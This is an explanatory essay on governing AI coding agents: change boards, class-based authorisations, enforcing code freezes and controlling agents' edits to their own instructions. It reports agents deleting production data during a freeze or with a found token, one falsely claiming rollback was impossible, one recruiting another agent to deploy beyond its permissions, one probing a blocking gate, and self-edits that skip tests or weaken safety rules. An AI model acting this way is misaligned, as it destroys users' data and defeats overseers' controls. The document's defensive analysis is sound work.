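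That conclusion may not apply to a board that reviews only high-risk changes. *Management Practices for Software*, a set of notes on the book, says that requiring approval only for high-risk changes was not significantly correlated with performance.

DORA surveyed almost 1,000 people for its *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019* report. Respondents were 2.6 times as likely to be in the lowest of four performance groups if significant changes needed approval from a board or senior manager. DORA found no evidence that formal approval was associated with fewer failed changes. It did find support for the idea that approval could cause failures, because delays lead teams to save up work for larger releases, where more can go wrong.

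The 2.6 figure sounds worse than it is, because only 12% of respondents were low performers. If half of all respondents had a formal process, about 17% of that half would be low performers, compared with 7% of the rest.

The survey also can't show that boards cause poor performance. DORA recruited people through mailing lists and social media and asked them to pass the survey on, so the sample probably leaned towards organisations that already used modern release methods. Respondents described their approval process and their results at the same time, so the survey can't show which came first. Bad releases may have led some organisations to create boards, and DORA says organisations often react to failures by adding approvals. The link between approvals and performance was statistically significant at the 5% level, while most links in the model passed a much stricter test.

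The survey also measured failure coarsely. Its best category covered failure rates from 0 to 15%, so the results would not have shown an improvement if a board had cut failures from 12% to 6%. Many financial firms have failure rates well within that range. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) examined over a million changes that a sample of firms made in 2019 and found that 1.6% caused an incident.

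The FCA's evidence on boards is mixed. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA publishes technology change management review* (2021) reports that boards approved over 90% of the major changes the FCA reviewed, and that some had never rejected one. Osborne Clarke's *FCA publishes analysis of risks and impact of new technology* (2021) calls this rubber-stamping. It may be, but teams can also fix or drop weak proposals because they know a board will review them. The FCA also reported that firms with strong governance and risk management made more successful changes, which supports governance generally but not necessarily board meetings.

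DORA recommends replacing external approval with peer review and automated checks. That was reasonable advice in 2019, when a colleague usually had time to read the change. If agents produce more changes than the billing team can read, abolishing the board won't solve the problem.

### How long would each change get?

Suppose a repository receives 400 changes a week, about as many as Vercel's, and the board meets for two hours. If the board considers them all, each one gets

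7,200 seconds ÷ 400 = 18 seconds

This is barely enough time to read out the title and ask for objections. Even before coding agents, some organisations made too many changes to give each one that much time. King reports in *Major tech changes more likely to cause incidents* that firms in the FCA's sample averaged 35,000 production changes in 2019. That is about 670 a week, which would leave 11 seconds for each change in the same meeting.

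The board could discuss 12 of the 400 changes at ten minutes each, and would have to leave the other 97% to someone else. Discussing them all would take 67 hours a week. Choosing the 12 would take a person nearly seven hours, at one minute for each of the 400 changes.

### Authorising classes of change

The board could approve classes of change rather than individual changes. It would decide which classes are open to agents, which agents may make them, and what would end that permission. This extends ITIL's standard change, which is approved in advance. It also fits the role DORA leaves for boards, which is to coordinate teams, improve the release process and settle important trade-offs between speed and risk.

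Some 2026 guidance supports this view. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026) proposes an authorisation profile that turns company policy into a mandate for each agent deployment. INFORMS (2026), a professional society for operations research, published an article arguing that a company should be able to show, both at launch and afterwards, that any agent action was "bounded, authorized, and reversible".

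ServiceNow, whose software many companies use to manage changes, already sells a tool that helps define classes of change. ServiceNow's *Standard change template proposal AI agent* (2026) describes an agent that finds past changes similar to a given one, lets a user choose among them and drafts a template for a standard change. A template based on people's work may describe a change that was low-risk partly because the engineers who made it knew when to stop. The board should therefore authorise the change again before an agent uses the template.

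For the billing service, a standing authorisation might look like this:

| Term | What the board decides |
| --- | --- |
| Class | Changes that leave every amount the same when the release pipeline recalculates last month's invoices and refunds |
| Agent | The billing team's agent, under its own account, with the current model version and instruction files |
| Exclusions | Tax rules, access rights, database structure, the agent's instructions and the checks in this authorisation |
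| Approval | One billing engineer other than the requester, or two if nobody requested the change |
| Limits | Ten changes a week, and none in the last two days of the month |
| Way back | The on-call engineer can restore the previous version within 15 minutes and practises this monthly |
| Withdrawal | Any wrong charge or refund, two reverts or urgent fixes within 30 days, any change outside the class, or a new model version |
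| Owner and expiry | The head of billing is accountable, and the permission ends after 90 days unless the board renews it |

The release pipeline should enforce as many of these terms as it can by rejecting the agent's changes when they break a limit or when the permission has ended. The company should also test how it withdraws permission, because the INFORMS article warns of kill switches that exist on paper but nobody has tried under realistic conditions.

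The rounding change would fall outside this class. The pipeline would detect that some invoice totals had changed, so Hanna would have to take the change to the board. If the results listed each invoice beside its refund, someone from finance might notice that the two no longer matched. A board is good at catching this kind of problem because its members know different parts of the business.

The board would still be busy. If it kept 90 minutes of each meeting for normal changes, it could give nine of them ten minutes each. Standing authorisations would have to cover the other 391. If each allowed ten changes a week, the board would need 40 and have to renew about three every week, spending ten minutes on each. Ten minutes isn't long to examine a permission that allows about 130 changes before it expires. If the board raised the weekly limits, it would have fewer authorisations to renew,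 but a bad one would do more damage.

### What a standing authorisation can miss

Permitted changes can conflict. Suppose one agent changes the word "Total" on invoices to "Amount due". The same week, another agent configures the accounting system to read each invoice by looking for the word "Total". Neither change alters an amount, and each works alone, but together they stop the accounts from updating. A merge queue would catch this only if a test covered both systems.

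There are 76,245 possible pairs among 391 changes. Nearly all would be harmless, but if one pair in 10,000 caused a fault, the company would have seven or eight faults a week. The board can reduce the risk by limiting how many agents may change connected systems at once. This requires a full list of agents and what each can access. The INFORMS article says that organisations frequently can't produce one, and that separate teams often deploy agents without anyone considering the company's total exposure.

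An agent can also put a change in the wrong class. Suppose 20 of the 400 weekly changes need the board's attention, and the agent that sorts them misses 7% of them, the rate at which Vercel's classifier missed data-integrity changes. About 73 changes a year would bypass the board. The billing authorisation is safer because the pipeline checks the amounts instead of relying on the agent's description. But if no customer renewed a yearly plan last month, the recalculation wouldn't reveal a fault in yearly discounts.

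An agent could also use the emergency route to avoid board review. Under WaTech's *Change Management Policy* (2024), the service owner can approve an emergency change in place of the board, and separation of duties can be postponed. Urgent changes qualify for automatic approval if they relate to an open high-priority or critical incident. These rules make sense when people report the incidents, but an agent that could open an incident and set its priority could qualify its own changes for automatic approval. A company with similar rules should not give that ability to any agent that proposes changes.

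### Anthropic's launch review

Anthropic has gone further by letting teams approve their own projects if Claude rates the launch low-risk. In *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, Clinton explains how the company automated its project security review, which traditionally took place before coding began. Claude compares a project's design document with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, and suggests ways to reduce the risks. Anthropic later connected the system to an internal index of policies, past decisions and related systems. The security team allowed teams to approve their own projects once it trusted Claude's risk assessments.

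This is authorisation by class, with Claude deciding which launches belong to the class. Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, says it saved the application security team most of its time, but gives no figures for how often Claude's ratings were wrong. The team that wants to launch also has a lot of influence over the result, because it describes the project and then approves it. The internal index should reveal some omissions. But a security review can't replace a board's wider discussion, since a launch that miscalculated refunds might have no security flaw.

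Anthropic has other safeguards later in the release process. People review a sample of the code changes that Claude approves, with more attention to risky ones, and some codebases always require human approval. New AI reviewers start by posting comments for people to approve, while the security team tries to get malicious changes past these reviewers.

An authorisation should cover more than an agent's own permissions, as an incident at Anthropic shows. An agent that investigates alerts there can read production logs, write documents and post in company channels, but it can't deploy a fix. After a model upgrade, it asked another Claude agent, which could write code, to push the fix. A human review stopped the change. Clinton concluded that a company should limit an agent's access and actions, including its access to other agents, rather than rely on the agent's instructions or on beliefs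 about what the model can do. The billing authorisation above already lapses when the model changes, but the board should also list in it the agents that the billing agent may contact.

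## Will an agent keep to a code freeze?

The board's authorisation bars the billing agent from making changes in the last two days of the month, while finance closes its books. This small code freeze holds if the release pipeline rejects the agent's changes on those days. But many companies only announce a freeze in a message or write it into an instruction file, so the freeze depends on every agent complying.

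### Why an announcement was often enough

Companies freeze code when a fault would cost more than usual, such as during a retailer's busiest weeks, or be harder to fix, such as over a holiday when fewer engineers are available. Change windows serve the same purpose by limiting changes to hours when few customers are online and people who can fix a fault are at work.

A freeze can also give reviewers a stable version to examine. Anderson's *Collapsing the Security Review Cycle* describes the usual security audit at the firm Sigma Prime, in which the client freezes the code, the auditors review it, the client fixes the bugs, and the auditors review the fixes. Because the code doesn't change during the review, the auditors spend all their time on code that will ship.

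One announcement of a code freeze was often enough for human engineers. An engineer who knows the reason for the freeze can apply it to cases the announcement didn't mention, will probably remember it the next day, and would have to explain breaking it. An agent may have only the text of the rule, and only while that text is in its context (the material the model can read at that moment).

### The Replit deletion

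In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an investor and founder of the software business community SaaStr, spent about 100 hours building an app with Replit's AI agent. Replit is a platform where people create software by describing what they want. By 17 July, the eighth day, Lemkin was complaining that the agent hid bugs behind invented data, according to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*.

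Lemkin had declared a "code and action freeze". Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes his instruction as "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission". Lemkin wrote on SaaStr that he gave eleven warnings in capital letters. He also explained that the app used a single database for development and live data, which he hadn't realised, and that the agent had direct access to it.

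On the ninth day, Lemkin found that the agent had deleted the live records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies. The agent told him he could not roll the database back to an earlier version, which was false. Fortune reports that he recovered the data himself. The Stack pointed out that Replit's introductory documentation already described a rollback that covered database changes.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced several remedies:

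- separate databases for development and production;
- easier restoration of earlier versions;
- access for the agent to Replit's internal documentation;
- a planning mode in which users could talk to the agent without risking changes to their code.

heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reported that the database separation was still in beta and due to reach all users within weeks. Lemkin welcomed the changes but doubted that a planning mode would truly enforce a freeze.

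Replit now states in its documentation that the agent cannot modify the production database and can read only a copy of it. The agent can still delete a column from the development database, and that deletion reaches production when the user publishes the app. Replit asks the user to approve changes that could remove data, so the user still has to refuse them during a freeze.

The Stack noted that Lemkin did not publish his exact prompts or the whole sequence of events. Outsiders therefore can't check whether a later request seemed to override the freeze. The Stack also considered "production" too grand a word for a quickly built test project, but Masad confirmed that the agent had deleted production data while working in development.

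The agent's explanation of its motives is much weaker evidence. It wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking" after database queries came back empty. Like an agent's reasons for its code, this explanation may have been made up afterwards, and panic is a common excuse in human writing. Lemkin had also accused it, in his question, of deleting the database without permission during a freeze. The agent was wrong about the rollback, which was a simpler matter than its motives. A log of its commands and their results would be better evidence.

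### The 48,000 deleted files

In September 2026 a developer reported that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The only source is a Reddit post that the developer later deleted, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*.

The agent was repairing software that analysed historical stock-options data, which included rebuilding a testing environment. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* explains that this environment contained junctions, Windows links that make a folder stored in one place appear in another. The French report *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes* attributes the damage to the agent's clean-up script, which did not recognise the links, so it followed them into the live files and deleted those too. The script also damaged the local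 Git repository, so the developer couldn't use it to recover the files' history.

Lemkin's agent broke an explicit rule, whereas Claude Code was working on a test environment and apparently misjudged which files its script would affect. A more forceful instruction would probably not have prevented the second incident, because an agent can intend to stay inside a test folder and still delete live files through a link. Running the script under an account that could not write to the live files would have been safer.

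### Was the PocketOS deletion a different kind of failure?

On 24 April 2026 (the date given by the AI Incident Database), a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies. The agent's task was in staging, a copy of the system used for testing. PocketOS's founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent ran into a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data.

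To do this, the agent used an access token, a kind of password for programs, that it found in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know the token could also delete production data. Railway's programming interface carried out the deletion immediately, without requiring confirmation.

Crane mentions no code freeze, so the agent did not breach one, but its instructions did forbid "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asked for them. Crane treats the database deletion as a plain violation of that rule, although the agent had called Railway's interface, not Git. A person would have understood that the rule was also meant to cover deleting a database.

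The agent also wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. If it did, it misjudged what its action would affect, as Claude Code did. But the agent wrote this in a "confession" that Crane asked for afterwards, so it deserves as little weight as the Replit agent's claim that it panicked.

PocketOS is a different kind of case because nobody had given the agent production access for this task. It got access through a token it found. If a company withdraws an agent's own credentials for a freeze, the agent could still reach production in the same way, using a forgotten token on an engineer's computer.

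Crane wrote that every Railway token had full powers. In Railway's account of the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed but admits that the set-up process didn't make the choice obvious. Railway later recovered the data. In *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), it announced that customers now had 48 hours to undo deletions made through the interface, as they already did for deletions made on its website.

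### How reliably do agents obey a standing prohibition?

These incidents don't show how often agents break such rules. Several experiments give numbers, though none tested a code freeze in a real company.

Long sessions can exceed a model's context window, so agent software often replaces the older part of the conversation with a summary. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested whether models still follow a rule after this happens. Chen gave seven models a rule, filled the session with harmless work and then asked for something the rule forbade. No model broke the rule while its full text was in context. After the software summarised the conversation, models broke the rule in 30% of trials, compared with 47% when they had never received a rule. Chen used very short summaries, so the problem may be smaller in ordinary use.

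Violations rose by 14 percentage points for a ban on deleting production database tables, but by an average of 50 points for rules specific to one organisation, such as a spending limit. A code freeze is more like a spending limit, because it temporarily forbids normal work, in this case merging a tested change.

The rule's location also mattered. Summaries did not harm rules in the system message, a separate set of instructions that the software kept intact. For rules given as ordinary user instructions, violations rose by 50 points. Lemkin seems to have given his warnings as user instructions, although nobody has shown that a summary removed them. In Chen's tests, restoring the rule after every summary reduced violations to zero.

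A rule can lose its effect even without a summary. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) tested models in long debugging sessions, with formatting rules standing in for security rules. Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points in 73% of trials at turn 5, 33% at turn 16 and 20% at turn 25, but it included a required incident number every time. Gemma 4 obeyed the ban throughout, and Mistral nearly always obeyed most of the other bans. Even so, a company shouldn't assume that an agent is still following the freeze just because it adds the ticket number to every commit.

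*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) found a similar decline in adherence as agents wrote more code, based on 1,650 sessions. Neither the length of the instruction file, from 25 to 500 lines, nor the rule's position in it made a detectable difference. Shortening the file or moving the freeze notice to the top may therefore help little.

In real repositories, agents have a mixed record of following instructions. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) checked 2,053 instructions of many kinds against agents' commits. Agents followed 54.4% of the instructions in every relevant commit and 37.3% in none. The median instruction had only three relevant commits, which makes all-or-nothing results more likely.

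*A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) tested four agents on open-source projects' rules about AI. The agents did worst when a rule required them to refuse the work or hand it to a person, and none complied unaided. They rarely opened the file containing the rule, but even when the ban was quoted to them, three agents never refused and the fourth refused at most 10% of the time.

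This seems to conflict with Chen's finding that models always obeyed a rule they could see, possibly because Chen's rules were part of the agent's own instructions, while the open-source rules belonged to a project and conflicted with the task. If that is right, a company should state a freeze in the agent's own instructions, not in a policy document that the agent might never open.

*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) compared a written rules file with a gate, a program that sits between the agent and a service and blocks forbidden requests. With the gate in place, agents tried to cross a boundary in 5 of 90 steps, and the gate blocked every attempt. The 45 runs without the gate used a neutral file that didn't contain the rules, and forbidden requests reached the service in 7 of them. Because of an error, Dhuri never tested the rules file without the gate on the same tasks, so the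 experiment shows that the gate worked but not how much the written rules would have achieved alone.

One of Dhuri's agents, OpenCode with a DeepSeek model, behaved much like the PocketOS agent. In all five runs without the rules file, it used an access token it had found in the repository. In five runs with the file, it tried this once, and the gate stopped the token from reaching the service.

Even a high rate of compliance may not be enough, because one forbidden change can defeat the purpose of a freeze. Suppose agents handle 80 tasks during the billing team's two-day freeze, and each task has a 1% chance of leading to a forbidden release. If those chances are independent, the probability of at least one is

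1 − 0.99^80 ≈ 0.55

or 55%.

### Four places to enforce a freeze

A company can put a code freeze in an instruction file for the agent. A forbidden change then gets through if the agent doesn't load the file, loses the rule when summarizing its context, or goes ahead anyway.

A team can add **a check on the agent's machine**, such as a hook, a small program that the agent's software runs before each action and that can block the action. A hook doesn't depend on the model remembering the freeze, but a change can still get through if the hook fails to recognise it, has a bug, or someone has turned the hook off. Dhuri turned off the permission prompts in four coding tools, using a single setting in each. Crane cites an earlier case in which a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent ran more commands. A Cursor employee acknowledged a critical bug in the mode that should have restricted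 the agent.

With **a locked branch**, the hosting platform rejects merges whether or not the agent remembers the freeze. A change can still get through if somebody unlocks the branch or has an exemption, or if the change doesn't need a merge. In the Replit deletion, the agent sent a command directly to the database, so there was no commit or pull request for a locked branch to reject. Locking the branch also doesn't stop the pipeline from deploying code that the team merged before the freeze.

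The company can also **withdraw production credentials**, so that the agent can't log in to live systems. The agent can still make a change if it finds another credential, has a session open from before the freeze, or gets a program with access to act for it. Withdrawing credentials is hard when agents inherit engineers' permissions, as they reportedly did at AWS, because it also locks out the engineer.

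| Measure | Replit | 48,000 files | PocketOS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction | Failed | Unlikely to help | Failed, though the rule covered only Git |
| Check on the machine | Yes, if it blocked database changes | Only if it checked where the links led | Only if it recognised the request to Railway |
| Locked branch | No | No | No |
| Withdrawn credentials | Yes, once the databases were separate | No, the files were local | Only if they included the forgotten token |

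A company that wants a dependable freeze needs both a locked branch and withdrawn credentials, because they cover different routes to production. A written rule still helps, because an agent that knows about the freeze can prepare a change for later instead of looking for a way round the block. But the rule doesn't always work. In one of Dhuri's runs, an agent that had the rules file was refused several times and then listed the programs running on its machine, including the gate.

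### A permission that expires

Instead of withdrawing credentials by hand before each freeze, a company can give agents no lasting access to production. A separate service issues a credential for one change at a time, and this includes direct database commands. The rule could look like this:

```
When an agent asks to make a change in production:

If the calendar shows that no freeze applies, the normal approvals are required, and the end time is 30 minutes from now or the start of the next freeze, whichever is sooner.

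If a freeze applies, or the calendar is unavailable:
        Look for a valid exception for this exact change.
        If there is none, refuse.
        Set the end time to 30 minutes from now,
            or the end of the exception if that is sooner.

    Issue a credential that permits only this change
        and expires at the end time.

An exception is valid only if:
    two people approved it by touching their own hardware keys,
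    at least one of them did not request the change,
    it names the exact change and explains how to undo it, and
    it is less than two hours old.
```

Suppose Hanna's agent finishes the refund fix on the last afternoon of the month. It can write the exception request, but it can't touch a hardware key, so the service blocks the fix until Hanna and a colleague approve it. If the agent edits the fix afterwards, they have to approve it again.

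The agent must not be able to edit the calendar, the list of approvers or the service. The company also has to search for old tokens, because this rule would not have stopped the PocketOS agent from using the token it found.

### What does strict enforcement cost?

The most serious drawback is that an emergency fix can be blocked. Suppose a fault overcharges 50 customers a minute on the night of the freeze. The engineer on call has a fix ready but needs half an hour to reach a second person. In that time, another 1,500 customers pay the wrong amount.

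A company can reduce this delay by letting the on-call engineer restore the previous version without an exception. It can also keep an emergency account that one person may use alone, with an immediate alert to everyone else and a review the next day. This account lacks the protection of a second person, so its key must stay off any machine where an agent runs. If urgent security updates make exceptions common, the approvers may start to grant them without thinking.

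Work also piles up. At 200 changes a week, a two-week holiday freeze could leave 400 changes waiting. If the team released them all on the first morning back, any new fault would have 400 possible causes, so the team should probably release them over several days.

Long freezes for security audits are especially hard to maintain when agents write code quickly. Anderson describes a client that produces enough code every two weeks that Sigma Prime would normally need about four weeks to review it. Sigma Prime now reviews the changes as they arrive, then examines the final version as a whole. The client can keep working, but the auditors may have to read the same function three times.

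Withdrawing credentials can also stop an agent from doing useful work, such as investigating why an invoice is wrong. A read-only copy of the data, like the one Replit provides, avoids most of this problem. Railway's 48-hour undo would make an accidental deletion less damaging, but it wouldn't prevent an outage. During PocketOS's outage, its customers had people arriving to collect cars on a Saturday morning and no record of who they were.

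## What if the agent is changing its own instructions?

A company that writes its freeze into an instruction file relies on a file the agent may be able to edit. Agents already edit such files often. In *Agent Skill Evolution*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) traced the history of 3,159 skills, which are folders of instructions an agent loads for a particular kind of task. Of the 6,957 commits that revised a skill, 37.6% carried the signature of an AI agent or bot, compared with 40.5% of other commits in the same repositories.

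### What can an agent edit about itself?

The answer varies by product. This table is based mainly on Claude Code.

| What the agent edits | When the edit takes effect | Does it pass through a pull request? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction file in the repository | Next session, or sooner if the software reloads the file | Yes, before it reaches the rest of the team |
| Personal instruction file | Next session, or sooner | No |
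| Skill | When an agent next loads it | Only if the skill is in the repository |
| Stored memory | Next session, or when the agent opens the note | No |
| Tool settings, such as which outside services the agent can use | Depends on the setting, and may be at once | Only if the settings file is in the repository |
| Permission rules | Depends on the product, and may be at once | Only if the settings file is in the repository |

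A pull request protects only the shared copy of a file. Claude Code reads instruction files from the folder it is working in, so if the agent edits one on Hanna's computer, her next session there uses the new version before anyone has reviewed it. The edit can also take effect partway through a task, because Claude Code rereads the project's main instruction file from disk when it summarises a long conversation.

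Stored memory doesn't go through review. Anthropic describes an "auto memory" feature that lets Claude Code save notes for itself, such as corrections from the user. It is on by default in local sessions, and the notes stay on one machine, outside the repository. If Hanna tells the agent to remember that invoice changes don't need the slow tests, it saves a note that affects only her sessions. Her colleague's agent still runs the tests, and the repository has no record of why the two agents behave differently.

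An agent can also disable a rule without deleting it. By default, Claude Code ignores a project's `AGENTS.md` if it finds a `CLAUDE.md` or `CLAUDE.local.md` in the same folder or above it. `CLAUDE.local.md` is for private notes that users don't commit. If an agent created this file to save a small note in a project that relies on `AGENTS.md`, Claude Code would stop loading the team's rules on that machine.

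### Why is this different from an ordinary change?

An agent that changes its own instructions is both the author and the subject of the change, and a mistake can affect everything it does afterwards, whereas a mistake in the rounding rule affects invoices. An engineer can also propose a looser testing policy that makes her own work easier, but she and her colleagues will remember the old policy. The agent's next session may have only the new text. An agent that can rewrite its own instructions is even further from SLSA's idea of a trusted robot, which no one should be able to influence alone.

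A reviewer also can't tell from the text how the agent will behave. Wang and colleagues tested this with rules that maintainers had added to real skills, each naming a command, file or identifier. The researchers gave 16 models requests to which the new rule applied, with either the old or the new version of the skill. The share of answers that followed the rule rose from 25% with the old version to 66% with the new one, so about a third still didn't follow it. Four agents that could run commands in a test environment took the required action 16 to 36 percentage points more often with the new version.

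Adding a rule also made models use its command or file 2 to 6 points more often on requests that didn't need it. Removing a rule that duplicated another lowered compliance by 12 points in the 27 cases Wang and colleagues examined, even though such a deletion looks harmless.

If a reviewing agent reads its rules from the proposed version, an edit to those rules can affect the review of that same edit. Copilot has worked this way since July, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review customization and configurability improvements* (2026). A pull request that adds "don't comment on missing integration tests" can therefore stop Copilot from commenting on the tests missing from that pull request.

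Anthropic made the opposite choice for part of the configuration of Claude Code Action, its GitHub review tool. The tool now restores its settings folder and its list of outside tools from the target branch before it runs, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-47751*, an entry in a database of security flaws.

Even a rule that people have properly approved can weaken review if the authoring agent and the reviewing agent both read it. In Anthropic's set-up, both read `CLAUDE.md`, so a wrong rule there can lead them to make the same mistakes.

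### Ten changes after one edit

Suppose GitHub requires quick tests on every pull request to the billing service. A separate set of integration tests takes 40 minutes and checks the service together with the accounting system and the payment provider. According to the instruction file, agents should run these before opening a pull request. The company also runs them itself every Sunday night.

The agent waits for the slow tests after changing the rounding rule, and they pass because none of them covers refunding an invoice with fractions of a cent. It then adds a line to the instruction file: "Skip the slow integration tests when only invoice code changes." The line is at the end of the rounding pull request, and Hanna's colleague thinks it looks sensible and approves the whole pull request.

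The agent makes ten more changes from Monday to Friday:

| Change | Slow tests run? | Result | What could notice a problem? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–4. Correct a heading, add an order number, search old invoices faster, add a logo | No | Nothing breaks | There is nothing to notice |
| 5. Lengthen invoice numbers from 8 digits to 10 | No | The accounting system drops the last two digits | A reviewer who asks for the slow test results |
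| 6. Combine several refunds into one payment | No, because the agent treats refunds as invoice code | The payment provider rejects large refunds | A reviewer who knows the refund code, or a customer |
| 7. Reword the footer | No | Nothing breaks | There is nothing to notice |
| 8. Update a library that other services share | Yes | The tests fail because of changes 5 and 6 | The slow tests |
| 9. Repair both faults | Yes | The tests pass | There is nothing left to notice in the code |
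| 10. Add monthly subtotals | No | Nobody knows yet | Sunday's tests |

The slow tests catch the first fault three changes late, and only because change 8 happens to involve shared code. Until someone investigates, the library update looks like the cause. `git blame` then leads to changes 5 and 6, but not to the line that let the agent skip the tests. The revert rate stays at zero because the team fixes the faults instead of reverting the changes. Change 9 leaves the new rule in place, so the agent skips the tests again on change 10.

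The rule does save more than five hours of waiting, because the agent skips eight runs, and most of the changes it skipped them for were harmless. A narrower rule for wording and layout would have kept some of that saving. A safer solution is to make the slow tests a required check on GitHub. The agent could still skip them on Hanna's computer, but change 5 could not merge until they had passed.

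The outcome is also less predictable than it appears in the table. Anthropic warns that Claude may follow either of two contradictory instructions, so if the file still contains the older instruction to run every test, one session might skip the tests and the next might run them.

### Do agents write useful instructions?

In the best-known test, agents did worse with skills they had written themselves than with no skills. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has 87 tasks in eight fields, including software engineering, finance and science, graded by automated tests. Across 18 combinations of model and agent software, skills written by people raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%.

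For three of those combinations, the researchers also tried skills written by the agent. In one session, the agent read the task and wrote skills for it without solving it. In a fresh session, it then attempted the task with only those skills.

| Agent | No skills | Agent-written skills | Human-written skills |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
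| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

Bad advice from the agents may not explain all of these results. Li and colleagues found that in 10 of 12 runs they examined, the agent never opened the skills. In some Claude Code runs, writing the skill took effort away from the task. Wrong advice did cause some failures. In one task, a skill told the agent to convert units by a factor of 1,000, and the agent submitted a mass that was wrong by that factor. The researchers later changed that task's test to accept the agent's reading of the units, so even this example is debatable.

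*SoK* (2026), a survey of research on skills, reports that the loss was much smaller in an earlier version of the benchmark, at 1.3 percentage points, so the size of the effect seems to depend heavily on the set-up. *SkillGenBench* (2026) also points out that agents in SkillsBench wrote each skill after seeing the task and used it immediately, whereas the billing agent finishes a task and then writes down a lesson for later ones.

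Instruction files have shown smaller effects. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four coding agents on 300 tasks from popular Python repositories and 138 from less-known ones whose developers had already written instruction files. Compared with having no file, agent-generated files lowered the success rate by 0.5 percentage points on the first set and 2 points on the second, while developers' files raised it by 2.4 points on the second set. None of these differences was statistically significant, but the developers' files did significantly better than the agents' (p = 0.038).

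Agent-written files also raised costs by 20% to 23%. The agents mostly followed the files' instructions, including running more tests and reading more of the code. They used the tool `uv` 1.6 times per task when a file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend leaving out agent-generated files for now and limiting human-written ones to requirements the agent couldn't learn from the repository's documentation. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) cites a study with conflicting evidence on cost, in which `AGENTS.md` files reduced running time and the amount of text agents produced.

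Agent-written instructions can work better than human-written ones if a system optimises them. *Skill∞* (2026) reports a 60.7% pass rate on SkillsBench for skills its system optimised automatically, compared with 56.4% for human-written skills and 45.5% for none. Skills that an agent wrote without this process scored 42.9%. This is one result on one benchmark, but it suggests that using a rule without testing whether it helps is a bigger problem than having an agent write it.

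### How do useful edits go wrong?

The skipped-tests rule begins as a reasonable response to one task and causes trouble when the agent applies it more widely. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) studied this pattern in personal assistants that worked with a fictional user's emails, calendar and finances. After ordinary tasks, the agents could edit their instructions, memory or skills in response to feedback. The researchers then turned off editing and gave the agents new tasks, with no attacker involved.

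The agents that had edited themselves completed 47.2% of the new tasks, compared with 35.7% for unedited agents. They also broke a safety requirement in 316 of 720 tests, while the unedited agents broke none. That contrast exaggerates the danger because the researchers searched for cases in which only the edited agent failed. A fairer comparison covers all the tasks tried during the search, where edited agents failed in 32% of attempts and unedited ones in 24%. The search may have affected these figures too.

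The failures often began with a sensible shortcut. An agent combined information from several sources for one task, then made this a rule for every task. Rules containing "always" or "all future" often took priority over the original safety instructions. One agent wrote a tool that removed private details only on request instead of by default. Das and colleagues also found that some edits made agents more willing to act without authorisation.

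Memory can cause similar changes without anyone editing a rule. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) found that accumulated experience could make agents less safe, sometimes abruptly.

Documented drift in everyday development looks more mundane. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a developer describes a review checker that contained a different number of rules than its header stated. The mismatch may have been harmless, but it shows how easily a team can lose track of which rules are in force.

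### Which safeguards work?

The obvious way to protect instruction files, skills and settings in the repository is to have **human code owners** approve changes to them. The company has to list all of these files, including instruction files in subfolders and `REVIEW.md`, which holds rules for reviewing agents. Some companies already treat changes to their AI approver's rules as high-risk, and the same reasoning applies to an agent's instructions. The owner who approves a change shouldn't be the person who gave the agent the task. It also helps to require a separate pull request for these edits, so that reviewers don't miss a new rule at the end of a rounding change.

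A code owner still can't tell from reading an edit how the agent will behave, so the team should test important edits. For the skipped-tests rule, the team could look at the last 50 changes that involved only invoice code and count how often the slow tests failed. If they failed twice, the rule would have let two faults through. Other rules need a trial in which the agent repeats several old tasks with and without the edit.

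**Loading rules only from the protected branch** stops a proposed edit from changing its own review, but a team then can't try out new review instructions before merging them, as it can with Copilot. A company could get both benefits by running two reviews. The one using the approved rules would count, and the one using the new rules would only post comments.

Delaying an edit until the next session makes the agent's behaviour easier to trace, because each session runs under one set of rules. The developer in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* fixed a drifting list of skills this way, with a file that stays the same for the whole session and a fingerprint that shows which version the agent loaded. But a new session can start a minute later, so the delay gives little protection unless somebody also has to approve the edit.

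Permission settings that the agent can't edit are the most important safeguard for rules that matter. Claude Code enforces its settings whatever Claude decides, and a company can manage them centrally. But an agent with administrator rights on Hanna's computer may still be able to change them. The company can also turn a written rule into an automatic check. Dhuri cites a system that did this with rules from `AGENTS.md` files and achieved 88.3% compliance, compared with 67.0% when the same rules were only in the agent's prompt.

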